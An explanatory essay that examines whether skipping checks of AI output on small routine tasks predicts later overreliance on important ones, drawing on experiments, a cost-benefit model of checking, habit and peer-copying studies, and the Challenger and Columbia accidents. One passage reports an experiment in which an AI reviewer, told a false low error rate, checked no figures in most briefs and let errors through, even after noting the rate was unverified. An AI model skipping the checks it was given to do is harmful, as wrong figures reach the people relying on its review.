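# Low-stakes shortcuts as a leading indicator of overreliance on AI

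## What the claim says and the terms it uses

Employers who give their staff artificial intelligence (AI) tools usually expect them to check the output, but people often stop checking it on small routine jobs. A manager might treat this as an early warning, since someone who no longer reads AI output on low-stakes work may later fail to read it when the stakes are high. The idea comes from workplace safety, where managers watch small lapses in the hope of preventing large accidents. It is appealing because small tasks are far more common than serious failures, so an organisation that could learn from the small tasks would not have to wait for harm to occur.

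A hypothetical employee at a consulting firm uses an AI tool to summarize her weekly project meetings. Her team requires her to check each summary against her own notes before filing it. She does this for a few weeks, finds almost nothing to correct, and by March has stopped opening the summaries. In September she asks the same tool for an analysis of a client's market and sends it to the client without reading it. One of the figures is wrong, and the client acts on it. Her manager will probably see the unread summaries in March as a warning sign, but the manager is looking back from a single failure. Many of her colleagues may also have stopped reading their summaries in March and never sent a client anything they had not read.

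### Overreliance and shortcuts

Overreliance means accepting AI output that is wrong, or handing AI a task that should have stayed with a person. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) use a two-part definition of this kind in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, and they treat overreliance as behavior, regardless of the person's attitude. A programmer who accepts AI-written code with a security hole has overrelied even if she thinks poorly of the tool. Some researchers count only the acceptance of wrong output. Under the wider definition, if the consulting firm had ruled that people must write client analyses themselves, the employee would have overrelied in September even with every figure correct.

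Appropriate reliance means accepting AI output when it is right and rejecting or correcting it when it is wrong. Researchers call rejecting correct output under-reliance. Reliance is different from trust, which is an attitude. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, argues that measuring trust does not show whether people are relying on AI appropriately. For example, someone may distrust a system but have to use it anyway.

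A shortcut is the use of AI output without a check that the rules, or the person's own earlier practice, called for. The employee's unread summaries qualify on both counts, whether or not they were accurate. If the tool made no mistakes all spring, she took a shortcut every week without accepting any wrong output. A colleague who reads every line and still misses a wrong figure has overrelied without taking a shortcut.

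How harshly a shortcut is judged can depend on whether the outcome is already known. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, distinguish outcome grading, which is based on whether the AI turned out to be right, from strategy grading, which is based on whether the person had good reason to expect the AI to do better than she would. They imagine a task on which the human has been right 60% of the time and the AI 99.999%. A person who is unsure and defers to the AI has acted sensibly, but on the rare occasion when the AI errs, she gets a poor grade under outcome grading. In their other example, two identical loan applications receive identical AI advice, but one borrower repays and the other defaults. Under outcome grading, following the advice was right in one case and wrong in the other, though nobody could have told the two apart.

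Fok and Weld prefer strategy grading, and they seem right when the aim is to judge people. It suits running a business less well, because the client who acted on the wrong figure has lost money however reasonable the employee's expectations were. Strategy grading also excuses the employee less easily than it first appears to, because she could have used the tool and read the result without doing the work herself.

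Complacency, an older term from automation research, also depends on a standard for how much checking is appropriate. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, a paper that develops a questionnaire on the subject, gives three conditions that definitions of complacency generally share: a person is monitoring an automated system, she monitors it less often than some proper rate, and failures follow. Checking less than before is therefore not enough to count as complacency. Someone must first establish the proper rate, which is not obvious for meeting summaries. An observer also can't always tell whether a person has checked. Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, point out that a person who reuses AI text without editing it may have read it closely and decided that it needed no edits.

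### Low stakes and low scrutiny

A low-stakes task is one in which an undetected error would do little harm. A low-scrutiny task is one whose result nobody is likely to inspect, however much harm an error would do. The two often go together, so they are easy to confuse.

| | Nobody is likely to inspect the result | Somebody is likely to inspect the result |
|---|---|---|
| **An undetected error would do little harm** | Summary of a weekly internal meeting, filed and never reopened | Invitation to the office party, which the whole staff reads |
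| **An undetected error could do serious harm** | Case citation in a court brief | Price in a bid that two directors must sign |

Checking citations is hard to classify as low-stakes or high-stakes. The work is dull and clerical, and a supervisor who reads the brief for its argument will seldom repeat it. Yet an error can lose a case, and lawyers have already filed briefs that cite decisions an AI made up. *A Discipline-Agnostic AI Literacy Course for Academic Research* (2026) tells students to vary their checking with the tool and the task, but to verify every AI-generated reference individually by default, because general-purpose models invent references so often.

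The distinction affects what a manager could infer from the employee's lapse in March. Suppose she stopped reading the summaries because a mistake in them would hurt nobody. That reason does not apply to a client's market analysis, so the lapse is no cause to expect trouble in September. Suppose instead that she stopped because nobody ever looked at them. If she also expects the client to skim the analysis and file it, the same reason applies again, and her manager has some reason to expect trouble. The two cases look identical from outside. An organisation that sorts its tasks only by stakes will miss the difference, and it may also classify citation checking as routine clerical work.

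### The order claim and the prediction claim

A leading indicator is a measurement that changes before the outcome of interest and helps to predict it, while a lagging indicator counts harm that has already happened. *Using Leading Indicators to Improve Safety and Health Outcomes* (2019), a guide from OSHA, the United States workplace safety agency, describes a car assembly line where trips and falls hurt 22 workers in a year. The number of falls is a lagging indicator. Tools and air hoses left on the floor caused most of the falls, so the employer starts to track how often workers inspect and clear the floor, which is meant as a leading indicator. For AI at work, court sanctions and client complaints are lagging indicators, and the share of AI summaries that staff read before filing them could be a leading one.

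It is only a candidate, as one of the guide's scenarios shows. Workers clear the floor every day, but people keep falling because the clearing happens in the afternoon and the floor is cluttered again by morning. The employer's measurement is easy to collect and looks excellent, but it is unrelated to the falls.

The guide also mentions trucks that failed to stop, injuring workers who recalled hearing the brakes squeak beforehand. Such a squeak is a weak signal, an early and ambiguous sign of a developing failure that is easy to dismiss when it appears. A single unread summary is at most a weak signal. A leading indicator requires a measurement that is repeated and compared with what happened later.

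For low-stakes shortcuts to be a leading indicator of overreliance on AI, two claims have to be true. The order claim is that checks lapse on low-stakes tasks before they lapse on high-stakes ones. The prediction claim is that people or teams who skip checks on low-stakes tasks are more likely to fail later on high-stakes ones. People infer the second claim from the first without noticing, because "it always starts with the small things" seems to state both.

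An invented example shows that the order claim can hold whether or not early shortcuts predict failure. A firm has 100 employees. Fifty stop reading their meeting summaries in January, and the other fifty stop in June. In the autumn, ten employees send a client an AI analysis they have not read. All ten had stopped reading summaries months earlier, so the order claim holds. If five come from each group, the risk is 10% in both, and a manager who had spent the spring watching the January group would have gained nothing by it. If nine come from the January group and one from the June group, the risks are 18% and 2%, and early shortcuts do predict failure. Even then, 41 of the 50 people in the January group never send a client an unread analysis.

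*Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a small study, suggests how the order claim could hold while the prediction claim fails. Its 20 participants used a general-purpose AI agent for five tasks and rated how far they trusted it on each. Their trust varied by task. Their average rating for wanting to approve the agent's work before it went ahead was 4.65 for drafting an email, compared with 2.50 to 2.85 for three advisory or low-stakes tasks. People who decide task by task in this way will become less careful on low-stakes tasks first, while staying careful on high-stakes ones. The study is weak support because participants only rated their preferences, and their ratings of how much supervision and verification each task needed did not differ significantly. Stakes also don't fully explain the differences in trust. The most trusted task had moderate stakes, and the paper attributes this result to the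 agent only giving advice, which the participant could turn down.

The prediction claim also leaves open why the prediction works, if it does. One possible explanation is carry-over, the spread of a habit or level of trust from low-stakes tasks to high-stakes ones. Another is that some people are careless everywhere, and their carelessness shows on small tasks first only because they do so many of them. Either would give a manager a usable warning, but the remedies differ. Getting someone to read meeting summaries again might help the client analysis a lot if it breaks a spreading habit early, but it would do little if the person is careless everywhere.

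### Three readings of a skipped check

The employee's lapse in March may have been a sensible way to save effort, since nobody has time to check everything. The literacy course just mentioned treats uniform checking as a fault because it wastes time and keeps students from learning where a tool tends to fail. Anthropic (2025), the company that makes the AI model Claude, surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. They tended to give Claude work that was easy to verify or where quality hardly mattered, such as throwaway code for tracking down a bug. More than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than a fifth of their work, and they described checking Claude's output especially when the stakes were high. On this reading, a shortcut is evidence of good judgment and doesn't predict overreliance, though Lee and colleagues warn that people who think critically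 only when the stakes are high may lose the practice they need.

March may instead have been the start of a habit that spreads. The best evidence for part of this comes from Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*. They had 240 people work with a simulated AI on grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images, and fixed its accuracy separately for each task. The AI's accuracy on one task did not predict its accuracy on the next, so a rational user would have formed a new estimate each time. Instead, for every 10 percentage points higher a participant rated the AI's accuracy at the end of one task, their estimate at the start of the next was 3 to 4 points higher. Participants then revised that estimate at about half the speed the evidence warranted, and their estimates largely determined whether they accepted the AI's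 output. Good experience with grammar checking could therefore make someone less careful with a travel plan. But the experiment did not move people from trivial work to work that mattered, which is the crucial step in the consulting case.

Anthropic's interviews describe a progression that looks like carry-over. One engineer compared it to using Google Maps, at first only on unfamiliar routes, then for the last mile of mostly familiar ones, and eventually for the daily commute, following its detours without question. Many others also described handing over harder work over time. This fits the spreading habit, but it fits the sensible saving equally well, because the models were improving over the same period and a person who delegates more to a better tool may be judging it correctly.

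Or the employee may have been right to save her effort for documents that mattered but misjudged which ones did. Suppose one of the unread summaries gave a delivery date as July when the meeting had agreed on June, and a project manager who had missed the meeting planned from it. Some of the workers Lee and colleagues surveyed likewise saw no need for critical thinking on trivial tasks, and gave summarizing meeting minutes as an example. Such judgments will usually be right. When one is wrong, the shortcut has already caused a serious failure, so it can't be an early warning of one.

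A manager could begin to tell these apart by explaining the stakes and watching what the employee does next. If she was saving effort sensibly, she already reads what matters and will keep doing so. If she had misjudged the stakes, she will start reading the document once she learns what depends on it. If she was acting out of habit, she will carry on as before, or read for a week and stop again.

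### Kinds of evidence

Experiments can settle whether one thing causes another, because the researcher decides who gets which task. Researchers can also use seeded errors, which are mistakes deliberately placed in work to see whether a reviewer catches them. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) planted plausible falsehoods in an AI's answers and recorded the clicks, scrolling and pasting of 77 people who used it for a quiz, an article summary and a travel plan. Those who let more of the falsehoods through copied and pasted more and tended to skip reading the task at the start. The researchers argue that results alone cannot distinguish a person who relies on the AI for good reason from one who follows it blindly, and that the record of behaviour helps to tell them apart. However, the sessions lasted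 about an hour and a half, while the lapse in the consulting case took half a year. Experiments also seldom use professionals. Of the 22 that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices.

Researchers can use surveys to ask people in real workplaces which checks they dropped and why. The answers depend on what people notice about themselves and are willing to admit, and a one-time survey cannot show that one lapse came before another. Records of software work are better evidence of timing because they show who approved what and when, often for the same person over many months. But they seldom show whether that person read the work before approving it. Accident researchers in aviation, medicine and heavy industry have had decades to compare small deviations with later disasters, though their findings may not transfer to office work with AI.

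Court filings and databases of AI incidents cover failures that did serious harm or nearly did. They start from the failure, as the employee's manager did, and rarely include how the same person handled meeting summaries six months earlier. Most importantly, they omit everyone who skipped the small checks and never got into trouble, and nobody can calculate the 18% and the 2% without those people.

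## Why checks lapse first on small tasks, and when that predicts larger failures

An employee who checks AI output spends a little time to avoid a possible loss. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how likely she thinks an error is (p), how much the error would cost if it got through (L), and how much the check costs (c). If she skips the check, she expects to lose p × L. Assuming for now that a check always finds the error and that repairs are free, she should check when

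p × L > c

Suppose an error in a meeting summary would cost the consulting firm $50, and reading the summary takes $5 of the employee's time. If she thinks one summary in five contains an error, skipping the check costs $10 on average, so she should read it. If she thinks the figure is one in twenty, skipping costs $2.50 on average, so reading isn't worth the $5.

Checks are imperfect, though, and she is often not the last person to see the work. Let d be the chance that her check finds an error that is there, and r the chance that someone downstream would catch it anyway. Her check prevents a loss only when she finds the error and the next person would have missed it, so the rule becomes

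p × d × (1 − r) × L > c

If a check catches 70% of errors (d) and someone downstream would catch 50% of them anyway (r), checking the summaries is no longer worthwhile even when one in five contains an error, because a check saves $3.50 on average and costs $5. This reasoning is sound if someone downstream really is looking. If the employee and the project manager each rely on the other to notice mistakes, r is close to zero without either of them knowing.

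In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) lets the worker also choose how long to check. Longer checks find more errors, with diminishing returns, and each error she finds takes time to repair. In one example, an error takes five minutes to find on average, ten minutes to repair, and ten hours to put right if she misses it. Checking then saves time only if more than about 0.85% of drafts contain an error. Well above that level, each tenfold fall in the error rate shortens the best checking time by about 11.5 minutes. A sensible worker with a steadily improving tool would therefore spend less and less time checking each draft before she stopped checking altogether.

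### Nine correct summaries or 9,999 correct analyses

The employee's estimate of p changes as she uses the tool. Suppose she starts by treating every error rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. After n correct outputs in a row, she should estimate the chance that the next one is wrong as 1/(n + 2). This is the share of errors in her record after adding one imaginary error and one imaginary success.

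Now compare the $50 summary with a client analysis in which an error would cost $50,000, and assume that checking either one costs $5.

| Correct outputs in a row | Estimated chance of an error | Expected loss on a $50 risk | Expected loss on a $50,000 risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | $25.00 | $25,000 |
| 8 | 10% | $5.00 | $5,000 |
| 9 | 9.1% | $4.55 | $4,545 |
| 98 | 1% | $0.50 | $500 |
| 9,998 | 0.01% | $0.005 | $5.00 |

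After eight correct summaries, checking and skipping are equally good choices. After the ninth, skipping is better, so she stops checking. She would stop checking the client analyses only after 9,999 correct outputs. If she handles one of each a week, she stops checking summaries after nine weeks and would stop checking analyses after 192 years. The arithmetic alone therefore implies that checks lapse first on small tasks, even if she is never careless.

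The order in which checks lapse depends on the ratio of the cost of checking (c) to the loss from an error (L), so checks can lapse first on important work if it is expensive to check. If an error would cost $500 but checking for it costs $100, she stops checking after only four correct outputs, sooner than on the $50 summaries. Legal research and long pieces of code may be like this, since finding a mistake can take nearly as long as doing the work.

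Nine is also a small sample for deciding to stop checking. Under the same uniform prior, nine correct outputs still leave a 35% chance that the true error rate is above 10%, in which case she should have kept checking. Lijo points out that a user needs about three divided by the threshold in error-free checks to be 95% confident that the error rate is below it. That comes to 29 checks for the summaries and about 30,000 for the client analyses.

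Once she stops reading, she also stops learning whether the tool is still accurate. The rule leaves this out because it counts only the errors a check might catch today. *When Should Users Check?*, a 2025 model of when people should confirm an AI agent's steps, discusses how checking matters less for catching errors and more for keeping trust in line with performance as agents improve. A printed warning that the tool makes mistakes may not be a good substitute for checking. In the process model of *Verification Learning Theory* (2026), a stated error rate influences users less as they gain practice if they never encounter the errors.

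People seem to respond to p and c roughly as the rule suggests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when correcting took extra effort, and when they viewed AI more favorably. Few of them can have calculated an expected loss, but the rule holds as long as people check less when checking is a nuisance or an error seems unlikely.

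### The employee's loss and the firm's

So far L has been the firm's loss, but the employee makes the decision and bears only part of that loss. In *Delegation and Verification under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) model a worker who decides whether to hand a task to an AI and how hard to check the result. She weighs her own benefits and losses, which differ from the institution's. They show that even a perfectly rational worker with accurate beliefs about the AI can delegate too much and check too little by the institution's standard.

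Suppose a bad analysis costs the firm $50,000 but costs the employee the equivalent of $500, through embarrassment and a poor annual review. A $5 check is then worth it to her only until the AI has produced 99 correct analyses, which takes less than two years at one a week.

If someone is likely to inspect an employee's work later, her own check is less valuable to the firm, because the inspector may catch the error, but it can be more valuable to her, because the inspector may also find out who let the error through. When nobody will inspect the work, she may lose almost nothing from an error, even if the client would lose an enormous amount. Checks on such work can therefore lapse as early as checks on trivial tasks.

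Huang and colleagues also find that very small differences in the ability to verify AI output can lead to sharply different behavior. Of two workers who are almost equally good at spotting errors, one may check the AI's work while the other never does. A manager who waits for someone's checks to decline gradually may therefore get no warning.

### What would make the prediction claim true

Early shortcuts predict later trouble only if employees differ from one another in some way that affects both small and large tasks. If all employees face the same tradeoffs and reason in the same way, they all stop reading summaries after the ninth, and the manager cannot tell them apart.

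The difference may simply be that checking costs some employees more. If an employee reads slowly or has a heavier workload, each check might cost her $10, so she stops reading summaries after four correct ones instead of nine. If she too would personally lose $500 from a bad analysis, she stops checking analyses after 49 correct ones instead of 99. Her higher checking cost leads to both shortcuts, so the first predicts the second without causing it.

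General trust in machines could have a similar effect. Before their experiment on grammar, travel and image questions, described in the previous section, Biswas and colleagues measured how readily each participant trusted automation. For each additional point on a five-point scale, participants' estimates of the AI's accuracy at the start of a task were about 8 percentage points higher. A trusting employee may therefore stop checking sooner on every task, even if lapses on one task don't cause lapses on another.

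Carry-over happens only if skipping small checks, or seeing small tasks go well, changes what a person does on large tasks. This could happen by raising her trust in the AI, forming a habit, weakening her ability to check, or setting an example for her colleagues.

### Trust learned on easy tasks

If the AI does well on summaries, the employee may come to expect fewer errors in its market analyses too. In the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, roughly a third of any difference in participants' estimates of the AI's accuracy on one task carried over to the next. Once the analysis took those estimates into account, the AI's actual accuracy on the earlier task made no further difference.

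An effect of this size would not stop a rational person from making a cheap check on important work. Suppose a run of good summaries lowers the employee's estimate of the error rate on summaries by 20 points, and her estimate for client analyses falls by 7 points as a result, from 20% to 13%. With $50,000 at risk, her expected loss is still $6,500, far more than a $5 check. But if a proper check takes $75 of her time and an error would cost her personally only $500, she checks only while she puts the error rate above 15%, so the same 7-point drop is enough to stop her. Misplaced trust is therefore most dangerous where checking takes a lot of work or someone else will pay for the mistake.

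Trust also carries over more between similar tasks. In *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction* (2018), people watched robots succeed or fail at household or driving tasks, then rated how much they trusted the robot on other tasks. Their trust changed most for tasks of the same kind, but it also changed measurably for different kinds. By that pattern, after seeing good meeting summaries, the employee should relax their checks on contract summaries more than on market analyses.

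In one experiment, a mistaken belief about the error rate was enough to make an AI reviewer skip checks. Lijo had Claude Sonnet 5.5 check short financial briefs, each containing nine figures, against company filings. The instructions said that looking up a figure took three minutes and that an error reaching the client would lose ten hours, so checking every figure saved time on average if more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error. The actual rate was 30%. When Lijo gave the reviewer the true rate, it looked up figures in all 40 briefs and let no errors through. When Lijo told it that the rate was 3%, it looked up nothing in 29 of the 40, and wrong figures got through in 22.5% of the briefs. Advice to treat the 3% figure as unverified barely helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the model described the figure as unverified and then checked nothing.

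The result shows that an otherwise competent reviewer can fail because of one wrong number. Whenever the reviewer looked up a line that exposed an error, it corrected the error. These reviewers were AI systems that were told their costs, so the result is not evidence about how people behave.

### Habit

An employee who has clicked "accept" on hundreds of summaries may click it on a client analysis before thinking about the stakes. In that case, the checking rule no longer describes her behavior, because she is not weighing the stakes.

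Vance, Eargle and colleagues (2019) tested something close to this in *The Fog of Warnings*, with 600 people recruited online. Participants sorted pictures of Batman into photographs and cartoons, and after each picture they had to dismiss a harmless notice about their score. In place of one notice, most of them saw a security message, such as a request to share their location or install a browser extension. Some saw it after the first picture, before any of the notices, and others after the fifteenth.

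The location request looked most like the harmless notice. About 25% of participants accepted it if it came first, compared with about 46% of those who had already dismissed 14 notices. The researchers found a weaker effect for the extension request, which looked somewhat similar, and none for two messages that looked quite different. To test whether people were tired, they showed another group a picture of a yellow duck in place of the warning. Participants reacted to the duck no faster after 14 notices than at the start, which counts against tiredness as the explanation.

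The habit spread from trivial messages to one with real consequences, as it would have to if shortcuts carry over from small tasks to larger ones. It spread more when the messages looked alike. This suggests that employees at the consulting firm are more likely to carry over the habit of skipping checks if client analyses arrive in the same window as meeting summaries, with the same button underneath. However, the task took about five minutes, and dismissing a pop-up is much simpler than checking an analysis. The experiment cannot show whether a habit formed over months would persist when an employee knows a client is waiting for the document.

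### Lost practice

Someone who stops checking small tasks may also become worse at checking. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) makes the classic version of this argument about operators of chemical plants, power stations and aircraft. Engineers automate the routine work and leave people to supervise the machine and take over when something goes wrong. But manual skills deteriorate without use, and people recall knowledge more easily when they use it often. An experienced operator who has spent years watching a machine may therefore have lost the skill she needs to take over, which she has to do when conditions are unusual and demand more skill than normal.

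Bainbridge also noted that operators need to know the plant's current state. Some came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over suddenly has no time for this and must act on very little information.

Both problems could affect the employee at the consulting firm. Checking the meeting summaries against her notes gave her practice at spotting the tool's typical mistakes and kept her up to date on her projects. After six months without doing this, she may not notice that the market analysis contradicts something the client said in May. In the checking rule, d has fallen, and c has probably risen because she now has to look up what she used to know. Either change gives someone who is out of practice even less reason to check. She may also check the analysis dutifully and miss the error, and a manager who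 only counts checks will see nothing wrong.

Lee and colleagues base their warning about lost practice, described in the previous section, on Bainbridge's argument, but their survey was not designed to test it. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) provides some experimental support. In one of its experiments, 61% of participants with access to an AI said they had used it mainly to get answers directly. They were less likely to keep trying at later tasks than people who had used it for hints and explanations, or had not used it at all. Participants chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for answers may have been less persistent to begin with. The tasks also measured the ability to solve problems, which is related to, but different from, the ability to spot errors in someone else's solution.

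Bainbridge's argument leads to a different prediction from the argument about habit. If the employee has lost practice, telling her that a document is important will make her read it, but she will read it badly. She would need time to recover the skill.

### Colleagues copying one another

When one person skips checks on small tasks, the larger failure may be someone else's. If new staff see senior consultants file AI summaries without opening them, they may conclude that nobody at the firm checks AI output. Accident researchers use the term "normalization of deviance" for a group's gradual acceptance of such departures from the rules.

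*Influence of Role Models and Hospital Design on the Hand Hygiene of Health-Care Workers* found that hospital staff were much less likely to wash their hands if a peer or a more senior person in the room had not done so. But when that person did wash, staff were no more likely to wash than those who had entered the room alone. *Would I regret being different?* (2025) draws on an online experiment to argue that people imitate others' use of AI largely because they fear regretting a different choice. An employee who checks a summary that everyone else has accepted without checking may feel that she is wasting time. If she skips the check too, she will share the blame for any error.

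In *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (August 2026), Ahana Biswas (not the Biswas of the trust experiment) simulated how such copying might spread through a workforce. The simulation has 400 artificial workers who face 100 rounds of tasks. In each round, a worker does the task alone, accepts the AI's answer unchecked, or checks it. Workers who check learn whether the answer was right. Those who accept an answer unchecked learn less, and what they learn makes the AI look better than it is.

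Biswas modeled copying by making unchecked use of the AI more attractive to a worker when more of her contacts had done the same in the previous round. As Biswas increased this effect from zero, the share of choices in which workers checked the AI fell from 29% to 0.2%. Her index of overreliance, which counts the unchecked use of wrong or partly wrong answers, rose from 0.30 to 0.52. Without copying, learning from one another's experience of the AI's accuracy made workers' levels of trust more alike but hardly changed average overreliance.

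She then tried several remedies in a setting with a poor AI and hard tasks, where copying had reduced checking to 4%. Making checks much easier raised the rate only to 12%. Letting workers see when others checked raised it to 100%, but only because she made this influence very strong. Weaker versions had partial effects. This is more hopeful than the hospital study, in which good examples did not seem to help.

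The simulation shows what would follow if people copied one another in this way, but Biswas assumed the copying. She also assumed that the AI's quality and the network of contacts never change, and she presents the results as qualitative. A more basic limitation for the prediction claim is that the tasks differ in difficulty but a wrong answer is equally bad on all of them, so there are no low-stakes tasks from which a shortcut could spread. The simulation supports the idea that unchecked use can spread from person to person, but it doesn't test whether it spreads from small tasks to larger ones. Both would have to happen for junior staff who see summaries sent unread to start sending analyses unread.

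### When saved effort goes to larger tasks

There is a good case that skipping small checks makes serious failures less likely, because attention is limited. Ibrahim and colleagues note that people may accept a model's output without verifying it when a task demands more than they can process. Suppose the employee has three hours a week for checking. Reading the summaries takes two hours, and checking a market analysis properly takes three. If she reads every summary, she will have to skim the analysis, which she could have checked properly by skipping the summaries. A manager who treated unread summaries as a warning sign would flag employees who skip them to check more important work.

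*PA-User* (2026) simulates how people handle AI-generated content. The simulated user accepts, verifies or discards each item depending on trust, the stakes and how much of a limited effort budget is left. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model sets the stakes at 0.95 for medicine and 0.20 for simple explanations of everyday topics. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a quarter of the participants likewise said they decided whether to verify an answer by considering what an error would lead to. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants with money at stake asked for AI advice less often and were more accurate when they had it.

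This argument depends on what people do with the time they save. If the employee's manager sees that she has two free hours and gives her another project, the market analysis gets no more attention than before. The benefit may also be temporary. She could check analyses more thoroughly in the spring but lose touch with her projects, and so be worse at finding errors by the autumn.

### What each reading predicts in the data

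The previous section gave three possible explanations for the employee's lapse in March: she was sensibly saving effort, she was forming a habit that would spread, or she had misjudged which documents mattered. A firm could distinguish between them by recording the same people's checks on both low-stakes and high-stakes tasks over time.

| Reading | Low-stakes checks | High-stakes checks | After the firm explains the stakes |
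|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible saving | Fall as the tool proves accurate | Hold steady, or become more thorough | Little changes, because she already checks what matters |
| Spreading habit | Fall first | Fall later in the same people, soonest on tasks that resemble the small ones | Checks stay low, or recover briefly and fall again |
| Misjudged stakes | Fall on everything she considers minor | Hold steady, except on documents she wrongly considers minor | Checks on those documents recover and stay up |

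For the first few months, sensibly skipping low-stakes checks to save time looks the same as a habit of skipping that will spread to high-stakes work. In both cases, low-stakes checks fall while high-stakes checks hold steady, and the firm needs later records to tell whether the high-stakes checks continue. To test whether lapses on small tasks predict larger failures, the firm would also have to compare employees who stopped reading summaries early with those who stopped late, as in the earlier example of 100 employees.

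A fall in high-stakes checks does not prove a habit either. If the tool improves, p falls on every task, and a sensible employee will eventually check some larger tasks less, starting with those that take the most effort to check. The firm could test for habit by watching how staff respond when the tool gets worse at something, or when they start using it for unfamiliar work. Those who are weighing the risks should go back to checking once they know about the change, while those acting out of habit will carry on as before.

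Employees who check little because they are rushed, or trusting by nature, are harder to tell apart from those whose habit of skipping small checks has spread to large ones, since both groups skip both kinds. But rushed or trusting employees should neglect both from early on, whereas a habit takes time to spread. The firm could also choose some employees at random and require them to resume reading their summaries. If they then check client analyses more carefully than their colleagues do, the small checks were helping to maintain the large ones. If they check them no better, or worse because they have less time, the lapse in March was at most a sign of trouble, not a cause.

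## What accident research found about small deviations as warnings

Accident investigators often discover that people had been skipping a check or tolerating a fault for months or years before a disaster. These discoveries make it sound plausible that small deviations predict serious failures, but accident reports, like court filings, start from the failure and seldom record how often the same deviations led to nothing.

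### Weak signals

The idea of a weak signal comes from business planning. Igor Ansoff, a management scholar, argued in *Managing Strategic Surprise by Response to Weak Signals* (1975) that companies wait for precise information about a threat and then have too little time to act on it. He proposed that they take inexpensive steps while the signs are vague, such as watching more closely, and commit serious money only as the signs become clearer.

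If a manager at the consulting firm learns that an employee has stopped opening her meeting summaries, the manager could follow this advice by reading two of the employee's recent client analyses. That takes about an hour and makes sense even if most such lapses are harmless, but retraining the whole department would need better evidence.

Ansoff's advice helps only if someone recognizes the sign as a possible warning. Safety researchers have mostly studied cases where people saw the sign clearly, recorded it and decided it was nothing to worry about.

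### The Challenger O-rings

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint between two segments of a booster rocket. Two rubber O-rings sealed each of these joints, the second as a backup, with putty to keep the heat away from them. The designers expected hot gas would never touch the rings. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced how NASA and Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, came to accept that hot gas was reaching them.

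| Date | What engineers learned | What NASA and Thiokol decided |
|---|---|---|
| 1977–1979 | Under pressure the joint opens slightly instead of closing. Some NASA engineers call the design unacceptable. | Thiokol keeps the design. |
| November 1981 | On the second flight, hot gas erodes a ring by 0.053 inches. | Flights continue, and the top-level review before the next one does not mention the damage. |
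| December 1982 – March 1983 | The backup ring may not seal if the first one fails. | NASA waives its requirement for a backup. |
| February 1984 | Gas erodes rings in two joints on one flight. | NASA accepts some erosion. Thiokol calculates a maximum of 0.090 inches, and a ring with 0.095 inches of simulated erosion has sealed in the laboratory. |
| January 1985 | After a launch at 53°F, soot has passed the first ring in four joints, and heat has reached a backup ring. | Thiokol describes the condition as "not desirable but is acceptable". |
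| April – June 1985 | In a joint at a booster's nozzle, the first ring has eroded by 0.171 inches and never sealed. The backup has eroded too. | NASA imposes a formal constraint on launches, then waives it for every later flight. |

The amount of damage considered acceptable began at zero and rose as the damage increased. In *System Effects*, Diane Vaughan, the sociologist who coined the term "normalization of deviance", explains how this could seem reasonable at the time. She describes three kinds of signal. Some were mixed, because a flight with damage would be followed by one with less or none, which persuaded engineers that they had fixed the problem. Others were weak, because the circumstances seemed too unusual to happen again. Finally, signals became routine, as damage appeared so regularly that engineers took it as a sign that the joint was behaving as predicted.

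Vaughan had expected to find misconduct. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, she changed her mind because the records showed that NASA consistently followed its own decision-making process. Psych Safety's *The Challenger Launch Decision*, a summary of her 1996 book, even says that nobody broke any rules. This seems too strong, because the Presidential Commission found that staff had failed to report launch constraints to a higher level of management, as NASA's rules required. But official reviews did approve the larger decisions.

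Suppose the consulting firm first requires staff to check every AI summary, then one in five, then only those that look odd. Nobody takes a shortcut at any stage, because the rules no longer require the missing checks. A manager who counts shortcuts will find none, even as the firm checks fewer and fewer summaries.

NASA later repeated the pattern. Insulating foam fell from the shuttle's fuel tank on many flights, and engineers came to treat the damage as routine maintenance. In 2003 a piece of foam broke the wing of the shuttle Columbia, and another seven people died. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) compares the engineers' experience to an elastic waistband that stretched to hold ever larger deviations. It also records that NASA stopped flying, sometimes for months, over other faults such as cracked metal parts, because those faults could obviously lead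 to the loss of a shuttle. Much as a sensible employee might be careful with client analyses and relaxed about summaries, NASA's staff were careful about faults they believed to be dangerous and relaxed about foam, which they wrongly saw as a maintenance problem.

### Drift toward the limit of safety

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, explained more generally why work changes in this way. Psych Safety's *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society*, a summary of his best-known paper, describes three limits on how a job can be done. Beyond the first, the organization loses too much money to survive. Beyond the second, the workload is more than people can bear. The third is the limit of safe performance. Managers cut costs to stay away from the first limit, and workers save effort to stay away from the second. Both pressures move the work toward the third. According to the caption of Rasmussen's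 diagram, reproduced in Surfing Complexity's *Transgressing the boundaries* (2021), behavior "will very likely migrate toward the boundary of acceptable performance".

Suppose, as in the previous section, that the employee's manager fills the two hours she saves on summaries with another project. When she next falls behind, she can't save those two hours again, so she skims a contract summary, then part of a market analysis. Each change is small and relieves real pressure. Nothing has gone wrong yet, so she can't tell how much more she can skim before something does.

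This supports the order claim without relying on habit, because people under pressure give up the least valuable checks first and move on to others only if the pressure continues. It is also a reason to watch the workload, since the lapses might stop on their own if the firm let the employee keep the time she saved.

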